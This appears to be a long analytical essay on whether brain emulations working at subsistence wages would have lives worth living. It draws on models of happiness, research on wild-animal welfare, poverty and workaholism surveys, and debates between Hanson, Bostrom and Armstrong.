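Real harvests also depend on luck. In Rayo and Becker's model, as the smallest noticeable difference shrinks towards zero, the best scale approaches a single step, with the forager fully happy if her harvest reaches a benchmark and fully unhappy if it doesn't. The benchmark is the harvest she could expect from the best choice, given what is known about conditions.

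If conditions tend to carry over from one day to the next, yesterday's harvest can serve as the benchmark, and she is happy on the days when she beats it. Since she is already making the best choices she can, whether she beats it depends only on luck. If good and bad luck are equally likely, she is happy half the time, whether she usually brings home ten pieces or a thousand.

So neither success nor hardship changes her happiness for long. When she discovers a better tree, she is delighted on the first day, but then she judges the next day by that larger harvest. An injury that halves her harvest makes for a bad day, after which her standard falls too. If her standard depends on several past days, she takes longer to adjust, but her happiness still returns to the same level. This prediction broadly fits the observation in *Hedonic Capital*, a paper on well-being, that people recover from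 bad events and get used to good ones.

Including other foragers' harvests makes the benchmark more accurate, because a drought affects everybody. In one version of the model, the benchmark is the forager's own last harvest plus the change in the average harvest since then. If her harvest and the average both fall by ten pieces, the benchmark falls by ten too.

An em with a brain like this might cope well with a general fall in wages. If pay throughout its trade dropped from $50,000 to $25,000, its benchmark would fall by the same amount, so it might feel no worse about its income, even on the day of the cut. A pay cut that affected only one em would hurt for a while. But the model concerns feelings about achievements, and it gives no reason to expect an em to get used to a continuing threat of losing its hardware.

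Copying could also prevent an em from adjusting, because an em's benchmark takes time to change. Suppose an em that costs $1,000 a year to run takes a month's holiday, which costs about $83, and comes back eager to work. On its first morning back, its line saves its state and starts a thousand copies from it, each of which runs for one day. The holiday adds about eight cents to the $2.74 cost of running each copy. Every copy starts out eager, and none runs long enough to get used to being back. A line could also reuse a frightened state, so short-lived copies could spend their whole lives in whichever mood made them most productive.

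### The same incentive at two levels

Rayo and Becker's results hold for any finite limits on happiness. They use a scale from 0 to 1 for convenience, and in their model 0 could be either agony or mild contentment.

Imagine two equally able ems called Low and High. Low feels −10 when it fails at a task and 0 when it succeeds, where 0 is neither pleasant nor unpleasant. High feels 0 when it fails and +10 when it succeeds. Suppose that checking its work raises an em's chance of success from 60% to 80%. Checking then raises Low's average feeling from −4 to −2, and High's from +6 to +8. If the tedium of checking takes away one of those two points, both ems will still check, and they will produce the same work.

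The same is true for other tasks. If an em's worst feeling is L, the range of its feelings is R and its chance of success is p, its average feeling is L + pR. Effort that raises the chance of success by d raises this average by dR, whatever L is. Selection therefore favors neither Low nor High unless the level of their feelings affects their output in some other way.

The level makes a great difference to the ems themselves. In *Towards Welfare Biology* (1995), the economist Yew-Kwang Ng defines welfare as total enjoyment minus total suffering over time. By this measure, High has a good life and Low has a bad one, although an employer who saw only their work could not tell them apart.

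Low and High might be distinguishable if they could choose to be unconscious during a task, since Low would have reason to accept and High would have reason to refuse. If ems were free to quit, the difference could also affect output, because a line of Lows would keep losing workers. But a strong fear of death could keep Low from quitting, and an owner who didn't need its consent could ignore its wishes.

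The level could also matter if feelings can be harmful to produce. In an appendix to their 2005 draft, Rayo and Becker assume that the body has a preferred level of happiness and that moving away from it in either direction does some harm. Suppose the preferred level is 0, the harm grows with the square of the distance, and both ems succeed 80% of the time. Low then incurs 100 units of harm on one task in five, or 20 per task on average. High incurs 100 on four tasks in five, or 80 on average, so Low is much cheaper to run.

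A third em, which feels +2 when it succeeds and −8 when it fails, would have the same ten-point incentive but a lower average penalty for departing from neutral, at 16. It feels mild satisfaction most of the time and severe distress occasionally, and the two average out to neutral. But if bodies work best in a slightly cheerful state, the range with the lowest penalty moves up, and the average em is slightly cheerful too.

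### Where most offspring fail

A fish may lay thousands of eggs, but only a few of the hatchlings live to breed. Ng argued in 1995 that suffering should outweigh enjoyment among such animals, and he called the general claim the Buddhist Premise. His argument assumes that feelings use up resources. Genes spread best when success feels much better than failure, so selection should produce the largest gap in feeling between the two for a given amount of resources.

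Suppose that for every animal that succeeds in reproducing, n others fail. If x is the amount of resources used for the enjoyment of the one that succeeds, and y is the amount used for the suffering of each one that fails, the total is x + ny. Ng assumes that the same curve, f, relates resources to the amount of feeling they can produce, whether good or bad. He also assumes that the curve is concave, which means that each extra unit of resources adds less feeling than the one before.

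Moving one unit of resources from enjoyment to suffering provides only 1/n of a unit for each animal that fails. The gap is therefore largest when the last unit spent on suffering adds n times as much feeling as the last unit spent on enjoyment:

f′(y) = n f′(x)

Since n is greater than one and the curve flattens as resource use rises, y must be smaller than x, so each failure causes less suffering than each success causes enjoyment. Ng saw this as a kind of fairness between species, because the animals most likely to fail would suffer least from failing. But he thought failures would be so numerous that total suffering, n f(y), would always exceed total enjoyment, f(x).

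Groff and Ng (2019) showed in *Does suffering dominate enjoyment in the animal kingdom* that this last step was wrong. Ng had relied on a diagram, and the conclusion doesn't follow for every concave curve. If feeling is proportional to resources raised to a power a between 0 and 1, and there are n failures for every success, then one success produces n<sup>a/(1−a)</sup> times as much feeling as one failure. With eight failures for every success, the totals are as follows.

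| Power a | Enjoyment of one success, compared with suffering of one failure | Totals for the whole group |
|---|---|---|
| ¼ | 2 times as great | Suffering is 4 times enjoyment |
| ½ | 8 times as great | Equal |
| ¾ | 512 times as great | Enjoyment is 64 times suffering |

All three curves are concave, so by Ng's original argument suffering should have exceeded enjoyment in every row. When failures become more common, more animals suffer but each suffers less, and the shape of the curve determines which effect is larger. The em that felt +2 and −8 is an example of the middle row, because if the cost grows with the square of the feeling, the feeling grows with the square root of the cost.

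Groff and Ng replaced the original condition with a stricter one, that both the curve f and its square f² be concave. Because n equals f′(y)/f′(x) in the equation above, total suffering exceeds total enjoyment when f(y)f′(y) is greater than f(x)f′(x). Each of these products is half the slope of f² at that point. If f² is concave, its slope is greater at y than at x, because y is smaller, so suffering exceeds enjoyment. Biologists have some reason to expect diminishing returns, which would make f concave, but nobody has much idea what f² looks like.

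They also tried a logarithmic curve, because people perceive differences roughly that way. The difference between lines of 10 and 11 centimetres is about as noticeable as that between lines of 100 and 110. With this curve, the result depends on the amount of resources each animal can devote to feelings. Call that amount M, measured in suitable units. When failure is almost universal, average suffering minus average enjoyment approaches ln((M + 1)/2). In that case, suffering exceeds enjoyment if M is greater than 1. Animals with more intense feelings might therefore have worse lives on balance, though the step from seeing lines to feeling pain is only an analogy.

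The correction removed an argument that nature is bad on balance but did not provide one that it is good. Groff writes in *How much do wild animals suffer* (Freitas-Groff 2019), a post about the paper, that much of the writing on wild animals had relied on the 1995 result. He has also agreed that arguments of this kind deserve "relatively low epistemic weight" (quoted in *Don't overupdate on evolutionary cost-balancing arguments*). That seems right, since Groff and Ng point out that feelings might have evolved mainly to help animals focus. If so, how often animals fail would matter less than how often they need to concentrate.

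### Are ems like those offspring?

Ems resemble an extreme case of Ng's offspring in that copies are numerous and many would be short-lived. But a copy that runs for a day, completes its task and ends has done what its line made it to do, so it has not failed. It might feel much as a person does at the end of a good day's work.

Lenders would also avoid paying for many copies that failed, at least if each had to run for long. But at $1,000 a year, a copy costs only 11 cents an hour, so a company could afford to have a hundred copies work on the same design for an hour and keep the best result. Ninety-nine would then have failed, in a sense. If the company ended all the copies before comparing the designs, though, none would learn of its failure, and any unhappiness would come from the strain of competing.

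The closest match is probably the experiments Shulman describes, in which an experimenter alters thousands of copies and most of the changes do damage. Some of the damaged copies might suffer badly, but Ng's model hardly applies to them, because their suffering would be a malfunction whose strength selection has not adjusted.

The trade-off between good and bad feelings may not apply to ems either. It depends on feelings using up resources, but a computer that recalculates every neuron at every step would use about as much power for a happy em as for a miserable one. Feelings could still distract an em, which might lead an employer to reduce its pain or its joy.

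Ems would begin with feelings that evolved for other lives. *Don't overupdate on evolutionary cost-balancing arguments* compares mayflies with sea turtles. An adult mayfly lives for a day or two, so it has little use for pain that teaches it to protect its legs. Most baby turtles also die young, but a turtle that survives may need its limbs for more than fifty years. The young turtle probably feels pain at full strength, because it descends only from turtles that survived. A copy that runs for an hour has a short life like the mayfly's, but its brain is that of an animal that can live for eighty years. Unless engineers change that brain, the copy's short life will not make its pain milder.

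### Whether the most efficient work would be enjoyable

In *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, a passage from chapter 11 of his book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) warns readers not to imagine how they would feel if they had to work constantly and never saw their families. He also gives little weight to surveys that find most people fairly happy, because he thinks technicians could easily adjust an emulated mind's mood with the digital equivalent of drugs or surgery. Owners who wanted the highest return would then choose whichever mood produced the best work, whether or not it was a happy one.

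Hanson and Shulman expect engineers to have much cruder control over minds than this. But developers could also influence mood by choosing whom to scan, since they would have plenty of candidates even if they accepted only unusually cheerful people, or only unusually anxious ones. A mood that clearly improved work could therefore become common even without precise engineering.

Bostrom considers whether past human happiness gives any reason for optimism about ems. If people in most times and occupations have been at least moderately happy, moderate happiness was probably useful to them, and it might be useful to ems. He finds this argument weak, because a mood that helped hunter-gatherers on the savanna might not help a modified mind in a virtual office. Cheerfulness may also have spread because it makes people appear healthy, popular and confident of the future, and so attracts friends,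 rather than because it helps them work. If people evolved to be happier than their work required, competition might remove the excess happiness once it no longer impressed anyone.

Happiness would probably keep some of its social value among ems. Salespeople would still have to be pleasant, and colleagues who spend their whole lives in one team would have good reason to prefer cheerful company. But employers would have detailed records of how well each line worked, so they would learn little about an em's ability from its high spirits. Ems might also be able to sell things by acting cheerful without being happy.

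Bostrom also suggests that happy minds might use more energy than gloomy ones, or have flights of fancy that most employers don't want. An anxious determination to get through the work without mistakes might be the most productive attitude in most jobs. He imagines a worker on a steep treadmill, with aching muscles, whose next break is more than 49 years away and will also be its death. He claims only that nobody knows this to be false, not that it is likely.

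He allows that the opposite could also be true. Ems need not suffer injury or disease, and could work on virtual beaches and mountain terraces at little cost. If joyful eagerness were the best state for most jobs, their world could be close to a paradise.

In the comments on *Superintelligence 18*, a reading-group post about the same chapter, one reader doubts that ems would keep these comforts, because ems that cared about their surroundings might be less productive than ems that thought only of work. Another replies that a place can be luxurious without being distracting. A third suggests that luxury can provide only so much pleasure, which fits Rayo and Becker's model well. An em that always worked beside a lagoon would probably stop noticing it. Freedom from pain may be worth more than luxury, since pain is harder to get used to, but neither would make a worried em happy.

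Bostrom's passage describes a wide range of possibilities but gives little help in choosing between them. Its most useful practical suggestions are that somebody should keep the power to intervene if conditions become terrible, and that ems should perhaps have a way to end a life that has become worse than not existing. This option would give employers a reason to keep ems' lives above that point, though it would also favour ems that were too afraid of death to use it. Bostrom also raises a separate worry, that later minds might feel no pleasure or pain at all.

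### Reward and threat

Employers can motivate workers with rewards or threats. When wages are near subsistence, the usual rewards are expensive, and a generous bonus in free time could quickly make an em unprofitable. A threat that works costs almost nothing, because the employer seldom has to carry it out.

Ems that enjoy the work itself would need neither bonuses nor threats. They would cost no more to run than frightened ems and would need less supervision. This is probably the best economic reason to expect happy workers, and it becomes stronger as wages fall, because fewer employers could afford to pay ems extra for work they disliked.

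Threats work best in jobs where an employer can easily see whether someone has done badly. In a job that requires judgement, a frightened worker has reasons to hide mistakes, avoid promising but risky ideas and stop once the result is good enough to escape punishment. An em that loves the problem may keep going. Caplan's method of testing a few copies under threat, to set a standard for the rest, would work badly for research or for managing people, where nobody has a list of right answers and the value of a decision may not be clear until much later.

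Rayo and Becker argue that a single pass mark is a poor incentive when a worker knows more about a task's difficulty than whoever sets the standard. The worker has no reason to try if the target is impossible, or to do more than pass if it is easy. Feelings that rise gradually with performance would motivate the worker in both cases. Skilled ems would therefore benefit from having many degrees of satisfaction or disappointment, although the range could be entirely pleasant or entirely unpleasant.

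Enjoyment seems to help more than anxiety in work that depends on initiative, while anxiety may help more in work that consists mostly of avoiding errors. An em economy would need both kinds of work. But even at avoiding errors, a calm and careful person might do as well as a worried one, and would be less likely to break down.

### Replacing pain with degrees of well-being

The philosopher David Pearce has argued since the 1990s that biotechnology should eventually abolish suffering. Under his proposal, people would always feel good but would feel better when things went well, because people who were equally happy all the time would have no reason to do anything. A burn might reduce someone's happiness from wonderful to merely pleasant, and that drop would still make her pull her hand away.

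High is a simple version of such a mind. The example supports Pearce's central point that the difference between two good feelings can motivate as strongly as the difference between a good feeling and a bad one. It also answers the objection in *Don't overupdate on evolutionary cost-balancing arguments* that evolution would eliminate a permanently blissful animal because it would stop doing what it needed to survive. High's feelings still change with its success, so it still has reasons to act.

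A harder problem is that Rayo and Becker's model favours minds with a wide range of feelings. An em that can feel anything from −10 to +10 has twice the range of High, which feels only 0 to +10, and can distinguish smaller differences between its options. Extending High's range to +20 would make the two equal again, but engineers might not know how to do it, or the extra pleasure might need more hardware.

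A mind with a narrower range of happiness could lose very little of its ability to tell options apart. When the forager's happiness rose from 0 to 1 between harvests of 40 and 60, she could detect a difference of one piece of fruit. If her happiness could rise only half as far, she would need a difference of two pieces, but she could still easily choose between trees yielding 48 and 52. Half the range still allows fairly fine distinctions because the sensitive part of the scale moves to where the choices are. But even a small loss might be too much in a market where a 5% difference in output can decide which line survives.

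Pain also interrupts other thoughts, as when someone touches a hot stove, and a slight drop in pleasure might not. People born unable to feel pain often injure themselves seriously, but they have no warning signal at all, whereas Pearce would replace pain with a different signal. Ems have no bodies to injure, so they would most need warnings about mistakes, deadlines and other people. They might be able to take these warnings seriously without being miserable about them, as some people already seem to do.

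Engineers would have to make such a mind only once. If it worked as well as its rivals, copying it would cost no more than copying Low, and even a slight preference among buyers for happy workers could then determine which of the two became common.

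## What do poor and hard-working human lives show?

Theories about the purpose of feelings don't settle whether ems would be happy. Many humans have lived on very little, and some have worked almost all the time, so their lives may be a better guide. Hanson drew on such lives in his 2009 blog post "Poor Folks Do Smile". He argued that most people who ever lived were poor but had lives worth living, and that few suffered so constantly that they would rather have been dead. He wondered why a future full of poor people horrifies so many of the rich.

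One reader answered that rich people judge such a future by the poverty they can already see. Thousands of people starve to death every day, hundreds of millions are malnourished, and the poor are the most exposed to disease and disaster. Someone replied in the same discussion that poor people would certainly be better off rich, but that it doesn't follow that they would be better off never having existed. That is true, but the person replying also assumed that poor people's lives are good on average, which was the point in dispute.

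Another reader thought Hanson had chosen the wrong test. Someone who would rather not die may still not be glad to have been born, because living people have plans and relatives and fear death. A character in David Hume's *Dialogues Concerning Natural Religion* claims that people are "terrified, not bribed" into staying alive. The reader proposed asking people whether they would prefer never to have been born if this would have made their siblings, and to a lesser extent everyone else, richer. But this question combines how good a life is for the person living it with how it affects other people. An em might enjoy its life and still regret that each extra copy lowers the wages of the rest.

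Most of the people Hanson had in mind died long ago, and few of them could write. We know about medieval peasants mainly from a literate minority, who sometimes idealised them. Researchers can at least ask poor people alive today about their lives.

### How satisfied are people with little money?

National surveys seem to count against Hanson. The polling company Gallup asks people around the world to place their current lives on a ladder from 0, the worst possible life for them, to 10, the best. *High life satisfaction reported among small-scale societies with low incomes* (Galbraith, Barrington-Leigh and colleagues, 2024) reports that no country with a GDP below $4,500 per person averaged above 5.5 in the 2022 *World Happiness Report*, and only countries above $40,000 averaged more than 7. *A Reassessment of the Relationship between GDP and Life Satisfaction* (Proto and Rustichini, 2013)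 found that satisfaction clearly rises with national income up to about $15,000 per person and then levels off. If the same curve applied to ems, those near subsistence would be at the bottom of its steep part.

Galbraith and colleagues got a different result from their own survey of 2,966 people at 19 sites, in Indigenous and other rural communities that live mainly by farming, fishing, herding or foraging. Only 64% of the households had received any cash during the study period, so the researchers estimated incomes from the market value of possessions such as machetes, mobile phones and motorbikes. At most sites the estimate was less than $1,000 a year per person. Interviewers asked people to rate their satisfaction with their lives from 0 to 10. The average across the sites was 6.8, and four sites averaged above 8, which is as high as in the richest countries.

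These are some of the results:

| Community | Value of purchased possessions per person | Average satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| Farmers, western highlands of Guatemala | $560 | 8.6 |
| River dwellers, Juruá River, Brazil | $232 | 8.4 |
| Tibetans, Shangri-La, China | $3,149 | 7.9 |
| Tuareg, Illizi, Algeria | $24 | 6.9 |
| Mongolians, Ordos Desert, China | $4,376 | 5.3 |
| Bassari, Senegal | $27 | 5.2 |
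| Farmers, Chiredzi, Zimbabwe | $4 | 5.1 |

The Mongolians of the Ordos Desert had the most possessions of any community in the survey and were among the least satisfied. But the poorest communities generally gave low scores too. The six sites with possessions worth less than $50 per person averaged 5.6, compared with 7.3 for the other thirteen. Region or culture may explain some of this gap, since five of the six are in sub-Saharan Africa and all five sites that averaged 8 or more are in Latin America. Still, the poorest sites are the most relevant to life near subsistence, and people there were only moderately satisfied.

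The wording of the question also affects the scores. The World Values Survey, another international poll, asks about satisfaction instead of using a ladder. Its latest averages are about one point higher than Gallup's for the same countries, and they aren't significantly related to national income. If subtracting one point is the right correction, the 19 communities would have averaged about 5.8 on Gallup's ladder, which is still above every country with a GDP below $4,500 per person. But the gap between the two polls' averages seems to be largest at low incomes, so the correction may need to be larger.

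Interviewing methods also varied. At four sites, interviewers gave examples of things that might make a life satisfying or unsatisfying, such as good or bad health. Those sites averaged 5.8, compared with 7.1 at the other sites. The difference was not statistically significant, and with only four such sites it could easily be chance, but it is about as large as the gap between many of the communities.

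Having little money also doesn't mean having little to eat. Galbraith and colleagues cite a study of 33 similar communities in the tropics, where adults earned an average of $505 a year in cash from wages and business. Their total income was $1,852 when researchers included the value of crops, livestock and products from forests and other wild land. An em can't meet its needs this way, because it has to pay for all its computing and electricity.

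Some other studies of people outside the market economy have similar results. In *Happy without money* (2021), Sara Miñarro and colleagues studied communities in two countries and found the highest life satisfaction where people used money least. They measured well-being in three ways, so the result is less likely to come from one misunderstood question. *Subjective Happiness Among Polish and Hadza People* cites earlier fieldwork that found high satisfaction among Inuit, Maasai and Amish people, and the highest in the most traditional Maasai group.

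Urban poverty looks worse. In a 2001 study, Robert Biswas-Diener and Ed Diener interviewed 83 people in Calcutta who lived in slums, slept on the pavement or did sex work. On a scale from 1 to 3, they rated their lives as a whole at 1.93 on average, just below the midpoint, though they were generally more satisfied with specific parts of their lives, especially their relationships. These ratings are higher than many outsiders would guess, but too low to show that such lives are worth living. Economically, an em may have more in common with a poor city dweller who must find work and pay rent than with a farmer who grows her own food.

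Even where most poor people are dissatisfied, income can be a weak guide to how any one of them feels. *Conceptual Referents, Personality Traits and Income-Happiness Relationship* describes a sample in which more than 60% of people in the two poorest fifths were dissatisfied with their lives, compared with 27% in the richest fifth. Yet the correlation between income and satisfaction was only 0.23, so income accounted for about 5% of the variation in satisfaction between individuals. Household wealth accounted for about the same share in Galbraith's survey. About three in ten of the poorest people in the first sample were satisfied, and an employer choosing whom to copy might want only people like them.

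### Satisfaction, feelings and the zero point

A satisfaction score records a person's judgement of their life, which can be favourable even when they don't feel happy. The parent of a newborn may be exhausted and irritable all week but still say that life is going very well. To measure feelings, researchers ask people how they feel at the moment or how they felt yesterday. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the economist Angus Deaton compared both kinds of answer, using more than 450,000 responses to a survey in the United States. *The Relationship between Just World Beliefs and Life Satisfaction* summarises their finding that income and education were more closely related to people's judgements of their lives than to their everyday feelings. Health and loneliness were better predictors of everyday feelings.

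Kahneman and Deaton also found that everyday feelings stopped improving at an income of about $75,000 a year. Matthew Killingsworth, who used a phone app to ask people how they felt at random moments, found no such limit. In 2023 Killingsworth, Kahneman and Barbara Mellers published a joint analysis of reports from 33,391 employed American adults. For most people, happiness kept rising with income, by roughly the same amount each time income doubled. For the least happy fifth or so, it rose until income reached about $100,000 and then levelled off. The three researchers suggest that beyond that point, more money doesn't help people whose unhappiness comes from causes such as bereavement or depression.

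Extending this pattern down to subsistence would be risky. If every halving of income reduced happiness by the same amount, happiness would fall without limit as income approached zero, and hardly anyone in an American sample of workers is near that point. Very poor humans also risk losing food and shelter, whereas an em whose income fell would first lose free time and then, below a certain point, stop running.

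Measures of satisfaction and felt happiness don't show where a life stops being worth living. At some of Galbraith's sites, interviewers explained the scale by contrasting "a very fine, happy life" with an "unsatisfying, heavy and difficult life". A heavy and difficult life could still be better than no life, so even a life scored 0 might be worth living, but the threshold might also be 3 or 5.

The share of lives that count as worth living depends heavily on where the line is drawn. In Chiredzi, the farmers' answers averaged 5.1, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1.4. If the answers followed a bell curve, about 47% of these farmers would have lives not worth living with the line at 5, but only about 1% with the line at 2. Interviewing more farmers would not settle where the line belongs, because the uncertainty is about what the numbers mean.

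Feelings have a more natural zero, the point where an experience is neither better nor worse than being unconscious. But when people mark their mood on a line between "very bad" and "very good", the middle may not be that point. Even a perfect record of someone's feelings would show whether her life was worth living only if hedonism is true. A woman who has had a hard life but raised children she is proud of might reasonably think her life worth living, whatever her average mood. Another worry is that some people report satisfaction because they have given up hoping for anything better.

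Surveys also miss the people whose lives went worst. Galbraith and colleagues interviewed heads of households, so the averages exclude children who died young. This omission seriously weakens a claim about everyone who ever lived, since perhaps half of all children died before adulthood until modern medicine. It matters much less for ems, which begin as adults and don't catch diseases.

### Lives of constant work

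Ems would also work far more than most people do. Hanson discussed hard-working lives in his post "Are Workaholics Human?", whose title refers to people calling a life "inhuman" when they don't respect it or when it seems to contain too little culture. He later suggested that it would have been better to ask whether workaholics' lives are worth living. He thought a workaholic's life was worth at least half as much as an ordinary one, and possibly more.

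Some readers replied that this depends on why the person works. A man who loves his job is being paid to have fun, but another man may work to avoid painful memories. Psychologists similarly generally use "workaholism" to mean excessive work driven by an inner compulsion, which excludes working long hours for enjoyment or because one needs the money.

In a 2016 meta-analysis, Malissa Clark and colleagues found that workaholics tended to have more stress and burnout, more conflict between work and the rest of life, and lower satisfaction with their lives. These are correlations, and some people may have become workaholics because they were already unhappy. But the results suggest that Hanson was too quick to treat workaholics as evidence that constant work is compatible with a good life.

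In the same analysis, workaholism was associated with perfectionism but had little connection with conscientiousness, one of the traits Hanson expects employers to want. If that is right, developers could select very reliable people without filling the economy with workaholics.

Other researchers have studied people who are absorbed in their work, a state they call "engagement". They measure it by asking people how energetic and dedicated they are and how deeply they concentrate. In 2008, Wilmar Schaufeli, Toon Taris and Willem van Rhenen published a study of workaholism and engagement among 587 managers at a telecommunications company. Both were linked to long hours, but engagement was linked to better health and workaholism to worse health.

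Some people are both engaged in their work and compulsive about it. In a 2011 study of Dutch employees, Ilona van Beek, Taris and Schaufeli found that these "engaged workaholics" worked the longest hours, yet had less burnout than workaholics who were not engaged. If employers chose ems for the hours they were willing to work, they would probably get many of this type, who enjoy their work but feel uneasy when they stop. It is less clear that these ems would be the most productive, since a tired person may get very little done in an extra hour.

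How work feels matters more for ems than for humans, because work would take up more of their lives. Suppose work is slightly unpleasant, at −1, and free time is pleasant, at +3. A person who works eight of her 16 waking hours averages +1. If she works twelve, as Hanson expects ems to do, she averages 0. A short-lived copy that exists only while doing the job averages −1. If work were slightly pleasant instead, at +1, the three averages would be +2, +1.5 and +1.

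Many people put up with dull jobs because their evenings and holidays make up for them. Surveys that ask these people about their lives as a whole therefore overstate how good a short-lived copy's experience would be. It would be more useful to know how people, especially the most absorbed workers, feel during the working day.

A different problem, raised by one of Hanson's readers, is that many workaholics want to rise above other people and may not enjoy a world that contains billions of copies of themselves. A lawyer used to being the best in her firm would find every colleague in her line exactly as good. The reader suspected that employers might do better to copy people who enjoyed their work less but didn't mind being nothing special. An ambitious em could perhaps take pride in the success of its whole line, as sports fans do in their team's, but there is no human evidence on how well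 that would work.

### What carries over to ems

Poverty would in some ways be less bad for ems than it is for humans. Much of what makes human poverty bad is hunger, illness and the loss of children to them, and ems would escape all of these. If everyday feelings depend more on health than on income, as Kahneman and Deaton's results suggest, an em with perfect health and almost no money might feel better than most humans with the same purchasing power.

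Even the word "subsistence" may mislead. *What is "subsistence"?* (2009), a blog post responding to Hanson, argues that what a being needs to survive depends on how long it has to last and what threatens it. A mind that hoped to live for a trillion years might need an accelerator the length of a galaxy. The post imagines that freedom, curiosity and large private spaceships could one day be basic necessities, as a donkey and five acres are for a poor farmer. An em's necessities might include good company and interesting problems if it worked badly without them.

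But spending on a necessity may do nothing to improve the spender's life. The post compares future minds to the immune system, which uses a great deal of energy just to keep up with new infections. Similarly, an em that spent most of its income on security, or on proving its worth to employers, could have a poor quality of life despite a large budget.

In other ways, the human evidence is too favourable to ems. The people in Galbraith's survey had little money, but they had families and neighbours, and most lived close to nature. Galbraith's team does not know which of these things made them satisfied. In an article from McGill University, he suggests that relationships, spirituality and connections to nature may all be important, but that the causes could differ between societies. A team of ems that spend their lives together might do well if close companions matter most, but if children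 matter most, most ems would have lost their main source of satisfaction, and virtual nature would not replace it.

The survey suggests that community matters more to satisfaction than household wealth. When Galbraith and colleagues took account of which village people lived in, they could explain 35% of the variation in satisfaction, compared with 5% from household wealth alone. Villages' average wealth explained little of this. An em's satisfaction might likewise depend more on how ems treated each other than on whether it earned 10% or 50% above subsistence, but surveys of humans can't show how ems would treat each other.

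Comparisons with others might also soften the effect of low wages. Countries don't consistently become more satisfied as they grow richer, and one common explanation is that people judge their income by what others have, much as Rayo and Becker's forager judges her harvest. But Galbraith and colleagues found no clear sign that having richer neighbours made villagers less satisfied, though they could not rule it out. Ems might also compare themselves with the wealthy owners of the hardware they ran on.

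The people in these surveys were also more secure than ems would be. A villager who runs out of cash can often still fish or eat at a cousin's house, but an em that can't pay for its hardware may stop running within the hour. Most of these people also lived above Malthusian subsistence, the level to which Hanson expects wages to fall. The populations of most poor countries are still growing, which would be impossible if people on average had only enough to replace themselves.

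Finally, nobody selected these people for their work. In Galbraith's survey, about two-thirds of the variation in satisfaction remained after accounting for wealth and village. Some of this must be noise, because the same person may answer 6 one day and 7 the next. But if much of it reflects temperament, a few people will be content in almost any conditions, and developers could look for them. They would have reason to only if contented people worked at least as well as others, and none of the poverty surveys measured how well people worked.

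If ems ever existed, researchers could ask them whether their lives are good, but they would have to choose their questions carefully. A copy that started running this morning remembers the original's whole life. Asked how satisfied it is with its life, it may think of a marriage and a home that the original still has, and answer 8 out of 10. Researchers would be safer asking how the copy has felt since it woke up.

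## Does willingness to be copied and deleted show that a life is good?

Economists often trust people's choices more than their answers to surveys, and Hanson's defence of em lives relies partly on choices. His contract lawyer agrees to a copy only if she expects the copy to find its life worth living. In Hanson's later scenario, ems usually have a right to suicide, and those that can veto copies feel more ownership of their existence. So if ems keep running when they could stop, and keep authorising copies when they could refuse, they apparently judge their lives to be good, and they know those lives better than anyone else does.

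This argument from choice relies on two decisions, staying alive and agreeing to be copied, and someone might choose the first but refuse the second. In a LessWrong discussion of em lives, one middle-aged reader couldn't tell whether the good in 56 years had outweighed the bad. The reader had a spouse, a cat and a holiday to look forward to, expected death to be nasty, and had no wish to die. But if someone had proposed creating another person to live the same 56 years, the reader would have asked why on earth anyone would want to. Another reader knew several people who thought their lives weren't worth living but stayed alive to make the world better.

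Agreeing to be copied looks like the better test of whether a life is good, because a mind can refuse without dying. But the mind that agrees is different from the one that lives with the result.

### Unhappy minds that want to live

The mathematician Stuart Armstrong attacked the argument in a LessWrong post, "Malthusian copying: mass death of unhappy life-loving uploads" ("upload" is an older word for an em). He argued that competition would favour minds that want to continue, whether or not they are happy. Hanson had predicted much the same in 1994, when he wrote that most uploads "would value life even when life is hard or short". If evolution would give ems this attitude whether their lives were hard or easy, we can't use the attitude to tell which kind of life they have.

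Suppose there are 100 lines with one em each, and 40 are unhappy. Thirty of the unhappy lines choose to end. All 70 that remain want to live, and only ten of them are unhappy. But those ten then copy themselves faster than the rest, and grow to 100 ems while the happy lines still have 60. Now 100 of the 160 ems are unhappy, and all 160 would say they want to live.

The unhappy lines need some advantage to spread so fast, and the wish to live could provide one, because an em that is desperate to continue will accept longer hours and lower pay than one that is indifferent to continuing. If happiness gave the advantage instead, and the 60 happy lines copied ten times as fast, there would be 600 happy ems and ten unhappy ones. All 610 would still want to live, so the wish to live would be equally common in a mostly happy world and a mostly miserable one.

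Armstrong's title also mentions mass death. If an em earns $1,100 a year and costs $1,000 to run, a fall in demand that cuts its wage by 15%, to $935, leaves it unable to pay for its hardware. Another LessWrong reader compared a recession among ems to a failed harvest among peasants. An em that runs out of money might still keep its saved file, since storing a mind costs far less than running one, but if nobody ever restarts the file, the em has no more of a future than if it had been deleted.

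Hanson replied in the comments that almost any competitive future contains a great deal of death if we define death broadly. He didn't expect individuals to feel terror about it very often, because terror depends on their psychology and on how they think about their situation. This is a fair answer to the worry that ems would be afraid, but Armstrong's ems also want to live, and being calm about death doesn't satisfy that desire.

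Hanson then suggested that Armstrong must think most animals and most humans in history had lives not worth living, and must therefore want to stop change so that people like himself stay in charge. Armstrong answered that he would have preferred those lives to be better rather than more numerous. He said he wanted plenty of change, including more excitement, freedom and fun. He would accept a world without mathematicians, men or any copy of himself if that avoided the Malthusian one.

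When someone asked Hanson whether he wanted the em future to happen, he said that it depended on the alternative, but that adding trillions of ems with lives worth living to the existing billions of humans sounded good to him. Whether adding lives makes the world better is a further question. His answer also assumes that the ems' lives are worth living, which he and Armstrong disagreed about.

### When the wish to live is evidence

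In the example, the wish to live is at first evidence that a line is happy. Before anyone leaves, 60% of the lines are happy. All the happy lines want to live, but only a quarter of the unhappy ones do, so learning that a line wants to live raises the probability that it is happy from 60% to 86%.

Once the unwilling have gone, everyone left would give the same answer, so the wish to live is no longer informative. Copying then moves the odds to 60:100 without changing anyone's answer. The wish is therefore most informative about minds that nobody has selected for it, such as the first people scanned, and least informative about the descendants of lines that have won a long competition.

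An em's wish to live is also weak evidence that its life is good if unhappy ems are too frightened to die. If fear of death kept 36 of the 40 unhappy lines running, the wish to live would be only 1.1 times as common among happy lines as among unhappy ones.

A mind can also want something without enjoying it. In a 2020 experiment, Shelley Warlow, Erin Naffziger and Kent Berridge stimulated part of the amygdala in rats while they were near a rod that gave electric shocks. The rats became attracted to the rod and kept touching it, though it hurt them. An engineer who found a similar change in an em could make it strongly want to keep working without making the work any better for the em.

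One LessWrong reader asked what could count as evidence that ems' lives are not good, since any population explosion will include ems that want copies. Others suggested finding out who decides to make the copies, and whether ems want to run faster. A miserable em with secure hardware would have a reason to run slowly, because it would experience less each month. But a fast em might get better work, so its choice of speed would be informative only if speed didn't affect its job or pay. Offering ems the option of being unconscious during a task would be a cleaner test, and could tell Low from High.

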